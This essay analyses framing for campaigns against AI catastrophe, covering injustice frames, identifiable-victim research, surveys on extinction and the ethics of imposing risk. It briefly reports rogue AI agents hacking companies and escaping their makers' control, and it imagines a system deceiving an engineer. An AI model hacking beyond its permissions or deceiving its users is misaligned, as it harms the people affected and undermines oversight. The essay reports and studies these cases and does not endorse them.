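# Injustice framing for risks without present victims: AI catastrophe advocacy and its precedents

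## What makes a cause feel like an injustice, and a message resonate?

Social movements spend much of their effort explaining what is wrong, who is responsible and what to do about it, because people need to be told these things before they will march or strike. Sociologists call such an explanation a frame. An injustice frame presents the situation as a moral wrong that someone has done, and it provokes anger. Scholars have found injustice frames in almost every movement for political or economic change they have studied. Campaigns against AI catastrophe (human extinction, a lasting loss of human control, or mass death caused by AI or by people using it) fit this pattern awkwardly because the catastrophe has no victims yet and people disagree about who the culprit would be.

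Many people worry about the risks of AI, but few attend rallies about them. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which 64% thought the technology was moving too fast. About two dozen people came to a San Francisco rally in September 2026, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people attended a rally on 21 November held by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more advanced systems.

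Some gap between opinion and turnout is normal, and frames explain only part of it. The sociologist William Gamson, whose account of injustice is the usual starting point, gave several other reasons why people who agree with a cause stay at home. They may doubt that anything can change, their friends may not be going, they may have a sick child to look after, or the political moment may be wrong. Researchers therefore separate winning people's agreement ("consensus mobilization") from getting them to act on it ("action mobilization"). *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the field by two of its founders, describes the second task as moving people from the balcony to the barricades, whereas polls about AI measure agreement.

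### Injustice, agency and identity

Gamson, who took part in movements as well as studying them, wanted to know what kind of political thinking supports collective action. Benford (1997) recounts in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* that Gamson had 188 working people discuss public controversies, including nuclear power and affirmative action, in 37 small groups. Gamson searched their discussions, and media commentary on the same issues, for themes of injustice, agency and identity.

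Gamson uses "injustice" to mean moral indignation, not just a cool judgment that an arrangement is inequitable. This indignation is what cognitive psychologists call a hot cognition, a thought loaded with emotion. It also requires awareness of motivated human actors who carry some of the responsibility for the suffering. If a town's tap water makes people ill because of a mineral in the local rock, residents will be frightened and perhaps sad. They will be furious about the same water if they learn that a company knew its tank was leaking and kept quiet.

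An agency frame is the claim that people acting together can change the situation. The listener must believe that "we" can do something, not only that something can be done. An identity frame defines this "we", usually against a "they" with different interests or values. Gamson argued that without a "they", the target of action is likely to remain an abstraction, such as hunger, disease, poverty or war. Extinction by AI could easily remain an abstraction in the same way.

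He also claimed, more boldly, that all collective action frames are injustice frames. Benford and Snow found little support for this, since many religious, self-help and identity movements seem to do without one. But campaigners against AI catastrophe want governments to restrain an industry, which places them among the political movements in which injustice frames are common.

### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

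Benford and Snow cover similar ideas but divide framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and assigns blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for achieving it. Motivational framing gives people reasons to join in, such as urgency or duty. Of the components Gamson describes, injustice fits under diagnostic framing and agency under motivational framing, while identity comes in wherever campaigners distinguish their own side from its opponents.

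People can agree on a problem and still disagree about who or what is to blame. Peace groups in the 1980s all feared nuclear war but disagreed sharply about its main cause. Some blamed moral decline and others runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the international system or one or both of the superpowers. People can also be angry at someone other than the party they blame. Dutch farmers in one survey held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government, or at politics in general.

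How people diagnose a problem tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable to them. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Someone in the larger group may well hear an extinction warning and think of terrorists or hostile states. The natural remedy would then be to police misuse, and a halt to research may seem irrelevant. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another poll from September 2026, Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Still, 30% of the Quinnipiac respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. That share represents tens of millions of people, so disagreement about the remedy cannot explain why a rally drew two dozen.

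### Six conditions for resonance

Frame resonance is the degree to which an audience finds a frame believable and important enough to act on. Benford and Snow list three conditions for believability and three for importance. The cases in the table come from their review.

| Condition | What to ask | A case |
|---|---|---|
| **Credibility** | | |
| Consistency | Do the campaigners' claims agree with each other and with what they do? | Operation Rescue, an anti-abortion group, professed non-violence, but its tactics broke with that tradition and hurt its chances of wider support |
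| Empirical credibility | Can campaigners point to events that seem to bear the claim out? | Chinese students in 1989 pointed to Gorbachev's reforms as a sign that China could reform too |
| Credibility of the speaker | Does the audience see the speaker as expert or of high standing? | Disarmament groups invited former defence insiders, among them Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at rallies |
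| **Salience** | | |
| Centrality | How high do the frame's values rank in the audience's lives? | Conservative Protestants organised against pornography, which offended beliefs they held dear |
| Experiential commensurability | Does the frame fit everyday experience? | Many Czech women rejected the goal of equality after communism, because to them it recalled imposed jobs and exhaustion |
| Narrative fidelity | Does the frame fit stories and assumptions that the audience's culture already contains? | Ontario campaigners for publicly funded religious schools presented religion as a culture in need of protection, in a province that had come to value multiculturalism |

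Empirical credibility is how well a claim appears to fit events, whether or not the claim is true. The fit only has to convince some group of potential supporters. The review's example is Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves because they believed a spacecraft was following a comet and would take them aboard. Their evidence convinced hardly anyone else, which is why the group stayed small.

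The evidence for the six conditions is uneven. Benford and Snow introduce most of them with the word "hypothetically". In 2000 they knew of little research on consistency and no direct test of how much centrality matters compared with the rest. Narrative fidelity had by far the most case studies supporting it. So the list works better as a checklist than as a formula, and nobody has established how far strength in one condition makes up for weakness in another.

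### "AI may kill everyone"

This is about the shortest form the warning can take. Suppose the audience is adults who do not work on AI.

The sentence is as strong as it can be on centrality, because few people rank anything above staying alive and keeping their children alive, and caring about that doesn't depend on a listener's politics.

The claim that AI could cause human extinction had little empirical credibility for years because nobody can point to a past human extinction. Campaigners gained some evidence in September 2026. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies and a stark warning from inside the industry. "Suddenly the message clicks," said Joseph Miller, the group's director, who had been one of two people at its first protest in 2023.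 A hacking agent is decent evidence that AI systems can escape their makers' control, but the listener still has to supply all the steps from there to human extinction.

Credibility varies with the speaker. The insider warning behind that surge came from a researcher at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes how protesters then took the figure to Downing Street. Disarmament groups used their admiral in much the same way, although the admiral had left the defence establishment, while the researcher was speaking from inside the industry. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust need not extend to researchers, and a warning against one's employer's interest ought to persuade more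 than a sales pitch. Even so, Foot mentions sceptics who wondered whether the announcements were a marketing ploy.

Consistency suffers for the same reason. People at a company who believe that its technology has a one in ten chance of killing everybody would seem to have good reason to stop building it. They may have an answer, such as that worse people would build it otherwise, but the sentence does not include one. Campaigners outside the companies face a milder charge of inconsistency, because a petition or an afternoon outside Downing Street can look like a small response to the threat of human extinction.

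The sentence is weakest on experiential commensurability. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. He knows that road, and nobody has a comparable picture of extinction. His answer illustrates the condition, though one driver's view is not evidence about the public. Gamson, however, found that remoteness depends partly on the person talking. He had chosen some of his discussion topics because they seemed remote from daily life, but a vivid imagination or a convincing analysis can make a distant issue feel close.

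Narrative fidelity is harder to judge. Most people know stories in which machines turn on their makers, so the idea needs little explanation, but those stories have also taught people to treat it as science fiction. The audience matters too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI news, and the poll does not explain why their responses differed. Possible explanations include differences in the stories and loyalties through which each side interprets the news, and in which speakers each side trusts.

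A sentence could satisfy all six conditions and still not describe an injustice. "AI may kill everyone" has no wrongdoer, because its grammatical subject is a technology. "Companies are building something that their own researchers think may kill you, and nobody asked you" describes a risk of the same size, but it has a "they" who know what they are doing and a "you" whom they have left out of the decision. It also places the wrong in the present.

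### Four ways to bring a frame closer to its audience

Rewriting the sentence like that is an example of frame alignment, which means deliberately linking a campaign's frame to what potential supporters already believe. Benford and Snow distinguish four processes of frame alignment.

Frame bridging links two existing frames that share some logic but had been separate. A clear example is the campaign group Irreplaceable's call for a walkout on 20 October 2026. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* included an insider's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans. The partners listed beside it were a mix of groups, including a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. Each partner could keep its own reasons for wanting a freeze.

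Frame amplification takes a value the audience already holds and makes it more vivid. According to the same appeal, the people should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs". Someone with no opinion about extinction may still feel strongly about who decides the future of AI.

Frame extension widens a campaign's own frame to include concerns that matter to potential supporters but were not originally part of it. A group founded to prevent extinction that adds job losses to its demands is extending its frame. Unlike bridging, extension makes the campaign itself stand for more things. Studies in the review found that extension set off quarrels within movements about ideological purity, efficiency and turf. In the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, members extended the frame, and the movement became unstable when leaders could not accept the result.

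Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. Activists redefine as unjust what people had seen as "unfortunate but perhaps tolerable", as Benford puts it, quoting an earlier article he wrote with Snow. For AI catastrophe, this would mean persuading people who see a possible accident to see an injustice instead. Transformation is the most ambitious of the four frame alignment processes, and few studies had dealt with it explicitly when Benford and Snow wrote their review.

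Two researchers who studied West German protests of the late 1980s, including one against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, proposed that the more problems a frame covers, the more groups it can reach, provided that people find the connection between the problems plausible. It is an open question whether people would see a plausible connection between extinction from AI and, say, the water use of data centres.

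### Is resonance just another name for success?

The theory's own founders have pointed out a weakness in it. Benford complained in 1997 that researchers tend to start from a successful movement, work backward to its activists' frames, and credit those frames with the success. Researchers had hardly studied campaigns whose frames failed to resonate, and they had almost no working definitions for testing hypotheses. They also relied heavily on leaders' words, which are weak evidence of what the rank and file heard. Three years later Benford and Snow found the same fault in studies of contests between movements and their opponents. These studies mostly implied that the winners had used the most resonant frames, which is a tautology if winning is the only evidence of resonance.

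The AI protests show how easily this happens. The march in London on 5 December 2026 had about as complete an injustice frame as a campaigner could write. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed present AI harms (damage that AI already does to identifiable people or places), including what it called the theft of copyright. It said that women, racialised people and trans people were suffering in particular, and it pointed at the government and Big Tech. Yet Mills counted only hundreds at that march, against PauseAI's 1,000 or so a fortnight earlier. On Gamson's account the order should probably be the other way round. A determined theorist could rescue the account by saying that the extinction frame must have become more resonant that autumn, and then no turnout of any size could ever count against it. (Two crowds are also a very poor test. The organisers, their networks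 and the timing all differed.)

PauseAI UK's surge in September is consistent with the theory, but the sign-ups can't show what caused it. The group had been giving much the same warning since 2023, while the evidence and the speakers, two of the six conditions, changed. But both changed in the same few days, amid heavy news coverage, and Miller says the group had already been growing steadily for three years.

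Frames can also win for reasons unrelated to resonance. One study in the review found that the American civil rights movement settled on its "rights" frame because of who controlled the funding, which organisations political elites favoured and which ones the authorities repressed, rather than how well the competing frames suited the wider culture.

Researchers can answer the charge of circularity by measuring resonance separately from success. They can ask people whether a message seems believable and close to their lives before anyone knows whether they will act on it. They can also compare protesters' own reasons for coming with the organisers' frames, as the political scientist Pauline Ketelaars later did. Studying failed frames also helps, and the Czech case in the table is one of the few that Benford and Snow could cite.

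The best systematic test in their review came from Daniel Cress and Snow, who compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. They examined framing alongside organisation, tactics and politics as possible causes of the groups' results, and found six combinations of conditions that led to some kind of success. A well-developed diagnosis, remedy or both appeared across these combinations more persistently than any other condition, none of which appeared in more than three. This is real evidence that framing matters, though Benford and Snow warn against relying heavily on a single study. The study also measured how fully a group had worked out its frame rather than how audiences responded to it, and it concerned victims who were present and easy to identify.

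Anger is supposed to set an injustice frame apart, but it had received the least attention. Benford admits that he and his co-authors left emotion out of their 1986 article on frame alignment, and he says framing scholars kept writing about activists as if they were "Spock-like beings". Gamson had called injustice a hot cognition, but for years hardly anyone in the field studied its emotional side.

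## Do people need an identifiable victim before they act?

Framing scholars neglected emotion, but psychologists have studied it closely, often by asking people to donate money. Charities and journalists took from this work the simple lesson that people will help one person with a name and a face while ignoring a million without. That seems to be a problem for campaigners against AI catastrophe, who have no identifiable victim to show.

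That lesson combines three claims: that a named victim moves people more than a statistic does, that people can't see an act as morally wrong unless they see somebody suffering from it, and that movements can't grow without victims. The evidence for the first is much weaker than its reputation suggests. People do seem to look for a victim when they judge something wrong, although an unnamed or imagined one is often enough. Researchers have barely tested the claim about movements.

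### One child or millions

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran some of the most widely cited experiments on this question, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*. In one, they paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in a survey about technology, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics, such as the more than 11 million Ethiopians who needed immediate food aid. Others had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger or even starvation. People who read the statistics gave $1.17 on average, and those who read about Rokia gave $2.83.

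Half the participants had first read a short lesson about this tendency. Compared with the other half, they gave less to Rokia ($1.36) and about the same to the millions ($1.26). In a further experiment with 159 people, Rokia alone raised $2.38, the statistics alone raised $1.14, and a letter with both raised $1.43. If that result holds, a victim's story may lose much of its effect when a campaigner sets it beside a huge number.

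Small and colleagues attribute all this to sympathy, which people feel quickly for a particular child and which calculation can dampen but not create. Their data only partly support this explanation. People who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Their feelings did predict their donations better than the statistics readers' feelings did, but only among people who hadn't had the lesson.

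*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that the two letters differed in more than the number of victims. Rokia's letter had a picture, told a story, explained how the money would help her and dealt only with a child. The other letter had bullet points, no picture and nothing on what the money would do, and it counted adults as well as children. The experiment therefore largely compared a good fundraising letter with a poor one. Hart and colleagues matched the wording and varied the picture separately in a sample of 1,085 Americans, and found no significant difference between appeals about one girl and appeals about many.

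Pooled studies show little or no effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found an average correlation of .05 between identifying victims and helping them. Given how widely donations varied in the first Rokia experiment, a correlation of that size would have meant a difference of about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 that Small and colleagues observed. The average correlation was .10 for a single identified victim and slightly negative for an identified group. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the same studies, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and put the correlation at .002, equivalent to less than one cent. They also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment and estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in people's responses, with an upper bound of 0.3%. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the original paper's entry in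 an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as a failed replication.

The general rule that people need a name and a face before they care has not held up when retested, and campaigners shouldn't plan around it. However, *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, supports the related idea of "compassion fade", that people respond less as the number of victims grows. A photograph of one poor child may also still help a charity raise money.

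An older paper, *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), found that people gave more to victims who had already been chosen than to victims who had yet to be chosen, even without names or photographs. In a laboratory game, people who had kept their money could give some of it to players who had lost theirs. They gave more when the experimenters had already determined which player they would help, even though they knew that player only by a number. Similarly, people gave more to the housing charity Habitat for Humanity when the appeal letter said that the charity had already selected a family than when it said that the charity would select one.

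The failed retests don't count against this finding because they compared named victims with statistics, but two experiments from 2003 are limited evidence. If the finding is right, the victims of a future attack with an AI-designed virus should attract less help, like the family that the charity has yet to select. Extinction differs because it involves no selection. If it came within the decade, the victims would include nearly everyone who hears the warning, along with their children, so each listener is already a determined victim. It is still uncertain whether the harm will happen at all, and Small and Loewenstein's game did not test that uncertainty because its losers had already lost their money.

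### Does a wrong need a victim?

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues have proposed that people recognise moral wrongs by comparing them with a simple mental template, "an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient", where the "patient" is whoever is harmed. *The ABC of moral development* (2014) describes part of the evidence for this theory, called dyadic morality: a large survey in which people rated the minds and moral standing of adults, babies, animals and God.

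The template leads people who see suffering to look for someone who caused it. It also leads people who see a wrong to look for a victim. Somebody who condemns an apparently victimless act, such as burning a flag in private, tends to feel that it hurts someone, perhaps soldiers or the nation.

*Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) gives the example of Adam Clarke, who claimed in a nineteenth-century health guide that masturbation had been more disastrous than plague, war or smallpox. The paper presents this perceived harm as Clarke's reason for calling masturbation immoral. A sceptic might suspect that he disapproved first and perceived the harm afterwards. The theory allows for both, so examples like this one are a weak test of it.

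Smoking is a more useful case for campaigners. According to the same paper, people long treated it as a personal choice and condemned it morally only once it became clear that second-hand smoke harms children. Those children were statistical victims, in that hardly anyone who glared at a smoker in a restaurant could have named a child made ill by that cigarette. So a habit can become a moral offence without an identifiable victim, as long as people believe it hurts somebody who didn't choose it.

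Critics object that the template is too rigid. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (2021) proposes instead that people sort acts into "right" and "wrong" much as they sort other things into categories, and that this sorting shifts with context. It objects that Gray's group treats an agent and a suffering patient as necessary and sufficient conditions for a moral wrong, while decades of research on categories have found nothing so fixed. Another worry is that the argument is circular. If people will imagine a victim for anything they condemn, then finding a victim in every moral judgment shows little about whether victims cause the condemnation.

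For AI catastrophe the weaker version of the theory is enough. If perceived harm helps to turn a practice into a wrong, then people must believe that building dangerous AI endangers someone, and they can supply the someone themselves. The other half of the template, the intentional agent, may be harder to fill. (Identification may matter there too, since Small and Loewenstein later found that people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at statistical ones.)

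### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Focusing on victims can also obscure part of what makes extinction bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. Almost anybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction also destroys the whole human future. He expected most people to disagree.

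Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of this question by asking members of the public about catastrophes that killed 80% or 100% of the world's population. They counted a participant as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if the participant judged the step from 80% to 100% worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. Other participants got one of four variants. The first made the victims zebras, and the second had the catastrophe sterilize people instead of killing them. The third asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and the fourth described a wonderful future that humanity would enjoy if it survived or recovered.

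The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

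Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think this is because participants feel so strongly for those who die that they hardly consider what else would be lost. More people notice the loss of the future when the victims are zebras, or when humans become sterile and nobody dies, though the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. A simple reminder about the long term doubled the share of British participants who noticed this loss.

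Whether this matters depends on the campaign's goal. A campaign to prevent AI from killing billions of people only needs its audience to care about the deaths, not to see extinction as uniquely bad. It matters more to campaigners whose main concern is the loss of future generations, because pictures of mass death will probably keep attention on the present. Those campaigners' own reactions may also be a poor guide to how other people will respond. The far right column comes from a small group of 71 people whom the researchers recruited largely through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. But 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt, so a message that grips them may have no effect on people outside the movement.

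People can think human extinction would be terrible without making its prevention their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when a different sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came on average behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Car crashes came last, even though they kill identifiable people every day, so having real victims evidently isn't enough to move a problem up the list.

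Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by argument. They asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same about the death of everyone on Earth. Asking about the city first lowered the typical threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't significantly change how people would divide resources between extinction and ordinary problems. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value (multiplying how likely an outcome is by how much is at stake) did no better, and it lowered participants' median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

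These surveys date from 2022 to 2024, before the AI incidents of September 2026, and covered extinction from any cause. They also do not show why extinction ranks where it does. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may care more about relieving present suffering, but they did not test this closely.

### When victims tell their stories

In *Narrative and Social Movements*, Polletta and Chen give a mixed answer to whether groups that challenge the status quo benefit from telling their stories.

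Stories are most persuasive to people with no stake in an issue, and most of the public has no stake in most issues. Such people rarely weigh an argument carefully, but they may become absorbed in a story. In one experiment, readers had to circle every "false note" in a text, and the more absorbed they were, the fewer they circled. They also tended to adopt the beliefs that the story implied. Changes of opinion produced this way tend to last or even grow, but a story has no effect if its moral is too explicit. The main character does not have to be a victim. A story about an engineer who slowly realises that a system has been deceiving her could hold an audience just as well.

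Stories can backfire because audiences interpret new ones through familiar ones. In the 1980s, American women sued employers for sex discrimination, using statistics on hiring and promotion, but judges wanted individual victims. In the best-known case, against the retailer Sears, the judge said the plaintiffs might have won with "even a handful of witnesses" who could say that Sears had frustrated their childhood dreams of selling on commission. Children don't dream of selling on commission, and the real problem was that Sears's recruiting steered women away from the better jobs. When other plaintiffs did testify that they had wanted the dirty or stressful jobs usually held by men, courts often found them atypical or implausible.

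Battered women who had killed their abusers faced a different problem. To plead self-defence, a woman had to seem both a victim and a reasonable person making a decision, and audiences found it hard to see both at once. They didn't see a composed woman as a victim, or a broken woman's action as reasonable. In the early 1990s, courts acquitted only a quarter of the battered women who pleaded self-defence in homicide cases.

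The same trap can also keep people from joining a movement. Adult survivors of child abuse told one another stories of courage and pride at their own conferences, but on television talk shows they wept, clutched stuffed animals and spoke in childlike voices, often with a therapist beside them to interpret. Polletta and Chen, drawing on the sociologist Nancy Whittier's research, note that these appearances may have repelled other survivors, while focused anger might have drawn them in. Any injustice frame faces this problem, because it has to present the wronged as both sympathetic and powerful.

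The Sears case is a warning for AI campaigners in particular. An audience that insists on a victim will focus on a harm that already has victims, such as the suicides of chatbot users, even if the campaign exists to prevent a different one.

Polletta and Chen say that many claims about what makes a frame effective, including the need for a clearly defined adversary, are "more asserted than empirically tested", and they do not conclude that victims are necessary. PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups is a small piece of evidence that a campaign can grow without victims, since nobody had died or been injured in the events that prompted the sign-ups.

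### From a donation to a march

Nearly all the experiments on identifiable victims measure gifts of money, real or hypothetical. Giving away part of an unexpected $5 takes a minute, happens in private and appears to solve Rokia's problem. Joining a march takes an afternoon, depends on other people turning up and helps no particular person that day. There's little reason to assume that what makes people donate will also make them march.

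Hart and colleagues come closest to testing the step. Besides the Rokia experiment, they showed 924 Americans appeals about one poor single mother, five of them, millions of them, or one together with the millions. Both experiments measured donations, support for government aid, and willingness to volunteer, which included attending a peaceful march. The number of victims made no significant difference to any of these. But participants were more willing to volunteer, and much more supportive of government aid, when the mothers were American rather than Kenyan.

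The test has limits. Hart and colleagues combined marching with easier acts, such as donating school supplies, in a single score, which could hide an effect on marching alone. They also relied on survey answers, and people who say they would march may not turn up. Their scales covered sadness, distress, sympathy and guilt, but not anger. Nobody had wronged Rokia, so she could arouse pity without giving people anyone to march against.

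Some earlier research even suggests that focusing on a single victim can hurt a political campaign. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare more after seeing poverty presented as a widespread problem than after seeing one poor person's story. Hart had also found that people supported climate policy more after reading about the danger to many polar bears than to one. With human victims, this may be because a close look at one person leads the audience to ask what that person did wrong.

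In a conference abstract, *How Learning about Identifiable and Statistical Victims Motivates Support*, Trenfield and Sparkman (2023) proposed to test the contrast directly. They predicted that a named victim would prompt individual action, that statistics would prompt collective action, and that the two together would prompt both. The last prediction conflicts with the Rokia letter results, where adding statistics to her story removed most of its appeal. The abstract gave no results. A campaign group could run its own test by sending two versions of an invitation to random halves of its mailing list and counting how many people from each half come.

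## Can imposing a risk be an injustice before anyone is harmed?

An injustice frame can move an audience and still be false, because people sometimes get angry about wrongs that nobody has committed. The best argument that the frame is true for AI catastrophe is that AI companies are exposing everyone alive to a serious risk of death, though hardly anyone has agreed to this and most of the profit will go to other people. The argument's other premise is that exposing people to such a risk without their consent wrongs them, even if the harm never happens. If these premises are true, everyone alive is already a victim.

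The claim that imposing a risk can be an injustice before anyone is harmed is easiest to accept in a small case. In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who walks into her sleeping housemate's room, plays one round of Russian roulette with her, and never does it again. The gun doesn't fire, and the housemate doesn't wake. Bowen assumes that everyone will think the act matters morally, and most people would also say that the shooter wronged the sleeper. Philosophers disagree about why, and in particular about whether the shooter also harmed her.

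### Is a risk itself a harm?

The answer matters because many moral and legal rules depend on harm. John Stuart Mill thought society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the civil law of injuries, as Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm*. If a risk were itself a harm, people could invoke these rules against AI companies straight away.

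The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that imposing a risk can be an injustice before any injury occurs, because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks and are worse off as soon as one is imposed on them. Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, appeals to autonomy instead. People need enough safe options to plan a life, and someone who lays a trap on a path removes the option of walking there safely, even if no walker ever finds out. On Oberdiek's account, AI ought to be a particularly bad case, because a walker who learns of the trap can take another path, but nobody can avoid a risk of human extinction by going elsewhere.

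Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, denies that risk is a harm. He points out that people can want or not want almost anything, including danger, so a risk would harm only those who minded it. He also argues, as the student law journal *Lex Loci 2013* recounts, that risk disappears once we know all the facts. Someone who knew everything about the revolver would know whether it was going to fire. If it was, the sleeper faced an ordinary harm, and otherwise she faced nothing. Finkelstein replies that this argument assumes only bad outcomes count as harms, which is the point in dispute. Bowen replies that the sleeper could know everything about the gun before the shot without knowing how the shot would turn out, and she would still object. Even so, Bowen concludes that risk is rarely, if ever, harmful.

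Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks when the harm of being put at risk would occur. Imagine a lottery machine with 20 balls, wired to a gun that points at a man on a park bench and fires if ball 13 comes out. The man faces no risk before the machine starts or after the draw, when he is either shot or fine, and nothing touches him while the balls tumble. If a perfect predictor knew that ball 13 would stay in, anyone who shared this knowledge and was looking after the man's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe also answers Oberdiek. Suppose an attacker loads a blank that she believes to be a bullet. The one-in-six chance of killing exists only in her mind, so it can't take away anyone's options.

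Rowe separates the risk from the act of risking, and thinks the attacker still wrongs the man by pulling the trigger of a gun she believes is loaded. But he thinks the wrong is smaller because the risk itself harms nobody.

This distinction suits the AI case rather well. Finkelstein's version relies on objective probabilities, which come from how often something happens, and human extinction has never happened. The wrong of reckless conduct depends instead on what people believe, or have good reason to believe, when they act. Campaigners can therefore defend the claim that AI companies are wronging people now, but the claim that the companies are already harming everyone is much weaker. However, if Gray is right that people look for a harmed victim whenever they judge something wrong, they may be unmoved by the idea of being wronged but unharmed.

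Learning about a risk can also do ordinary harm. Bowen's sleeper, told the next morning, might buy a lock or move out. Someone who lies awake over AI, or decides against having children because of it, has also lost something. Campaigners help spread this fear. If the danger is real, the blame falls on the companies, just as we would blame the shooter and not the neighbour who told the sleeper. But campaigners who have exaggerated the danger deserve some of the blame.

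### A machine that might kill a million people

Suppose a company runs a machine in a city of a million people. Over a year, the machine exposes each resident to an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of death. The owners live elsewhere and make $500 million. On average, ten residents will die, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

Suppose also that every resident would have accepted the risk for $100. The owners could have paid them all and kept $400 million, but they didn't ask. The machine may well pass a cost-benefit test, since its profits exceed what the residents would have charged. The residents still have a complaint, because the owners took something that wasn't theirs and paid nothing for it.

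A second machine has a 1-in-100,000 chance of exploding and killing everyone in the city, and otherwise harms nobody. Each resident faces the same risk as before, and the average number of deaths is still ten. If only actual deaths could make the owners' conduct wrong, the first machine's owners would almost certainly be guilty and the second's almost certainly innocent, which seems hard to believe when both imposed the same risk on each resident.

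Extinction resembles the exploding machine because it would kill everyone or no one. Unless extinction is more likely than not, it will probably never happen and there will be no victims. An injustice frame then has to rest on the imposed risk.

### Why drivers don't wrong everyone they pass

A lack of individual consent can't be enough to make a risk unjust, because if every person could veto every risk, nobody could drive a car or put up a building. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly 1 in 8,500 of the population. That is more than ten times the risk in the imaginary city, yet drivers don't ask each pedestrian for permission to drive past. Oberdiek describes modern life as permeated by such risks.

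Ordinary driving differs from the machine partly because most people endangered by drivers also drive, ride in cars or buy goods that came by lorry. The legal theorist George Fletcher built a theory of tort law on this kind of reciprocity, and Hurd examines his theory in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003). Drivers also have to follow rules that other people made, on licences, speed and insurance. A drunk driver breaks such rules, which is why he wrongs a pedestrian even if he doesn't hit them.

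A better principle is that imposing a serious risk wrongs people when the imposers cannot justify its terms to them. AI companies could argue that their products may lead to new medicines and cheaper goods for everyone, and that their staff would die in an extinction along with everybody else. Unlike the machine's absent owners, the staff share the danger, but that doesn't settle whether the risk is justified. A drunk pilot's passengers have no less reason to complain when he is risking his own life too.

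The industry's case is weakest on who sets the rules. Drivers must follow speed limits set by others, but ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that President Trump has so far encouraged the AI companies to police themselves.

The size of the risk matters too. The warning that protesters took to Downing Street put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Even 10%, spread evenly over the ten years, is about 1% a year, or some 90 times the American road risk. Hardly any shared benefit would justify imposing that on people without their consent. But someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can accept the whole moral argument and still put AI in the same category as driving, so campaigners can't settle the moral question without also settling how large the risk is.

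### Today's adults, today's children and the unborn

Living adults have the clearest complaint about consent, because someone could ask them and they could refuse. Using a chatbot does not mean agreeing to a risk of extinction, any more than buying petrol means agreeing to a risk of a refinery fire.

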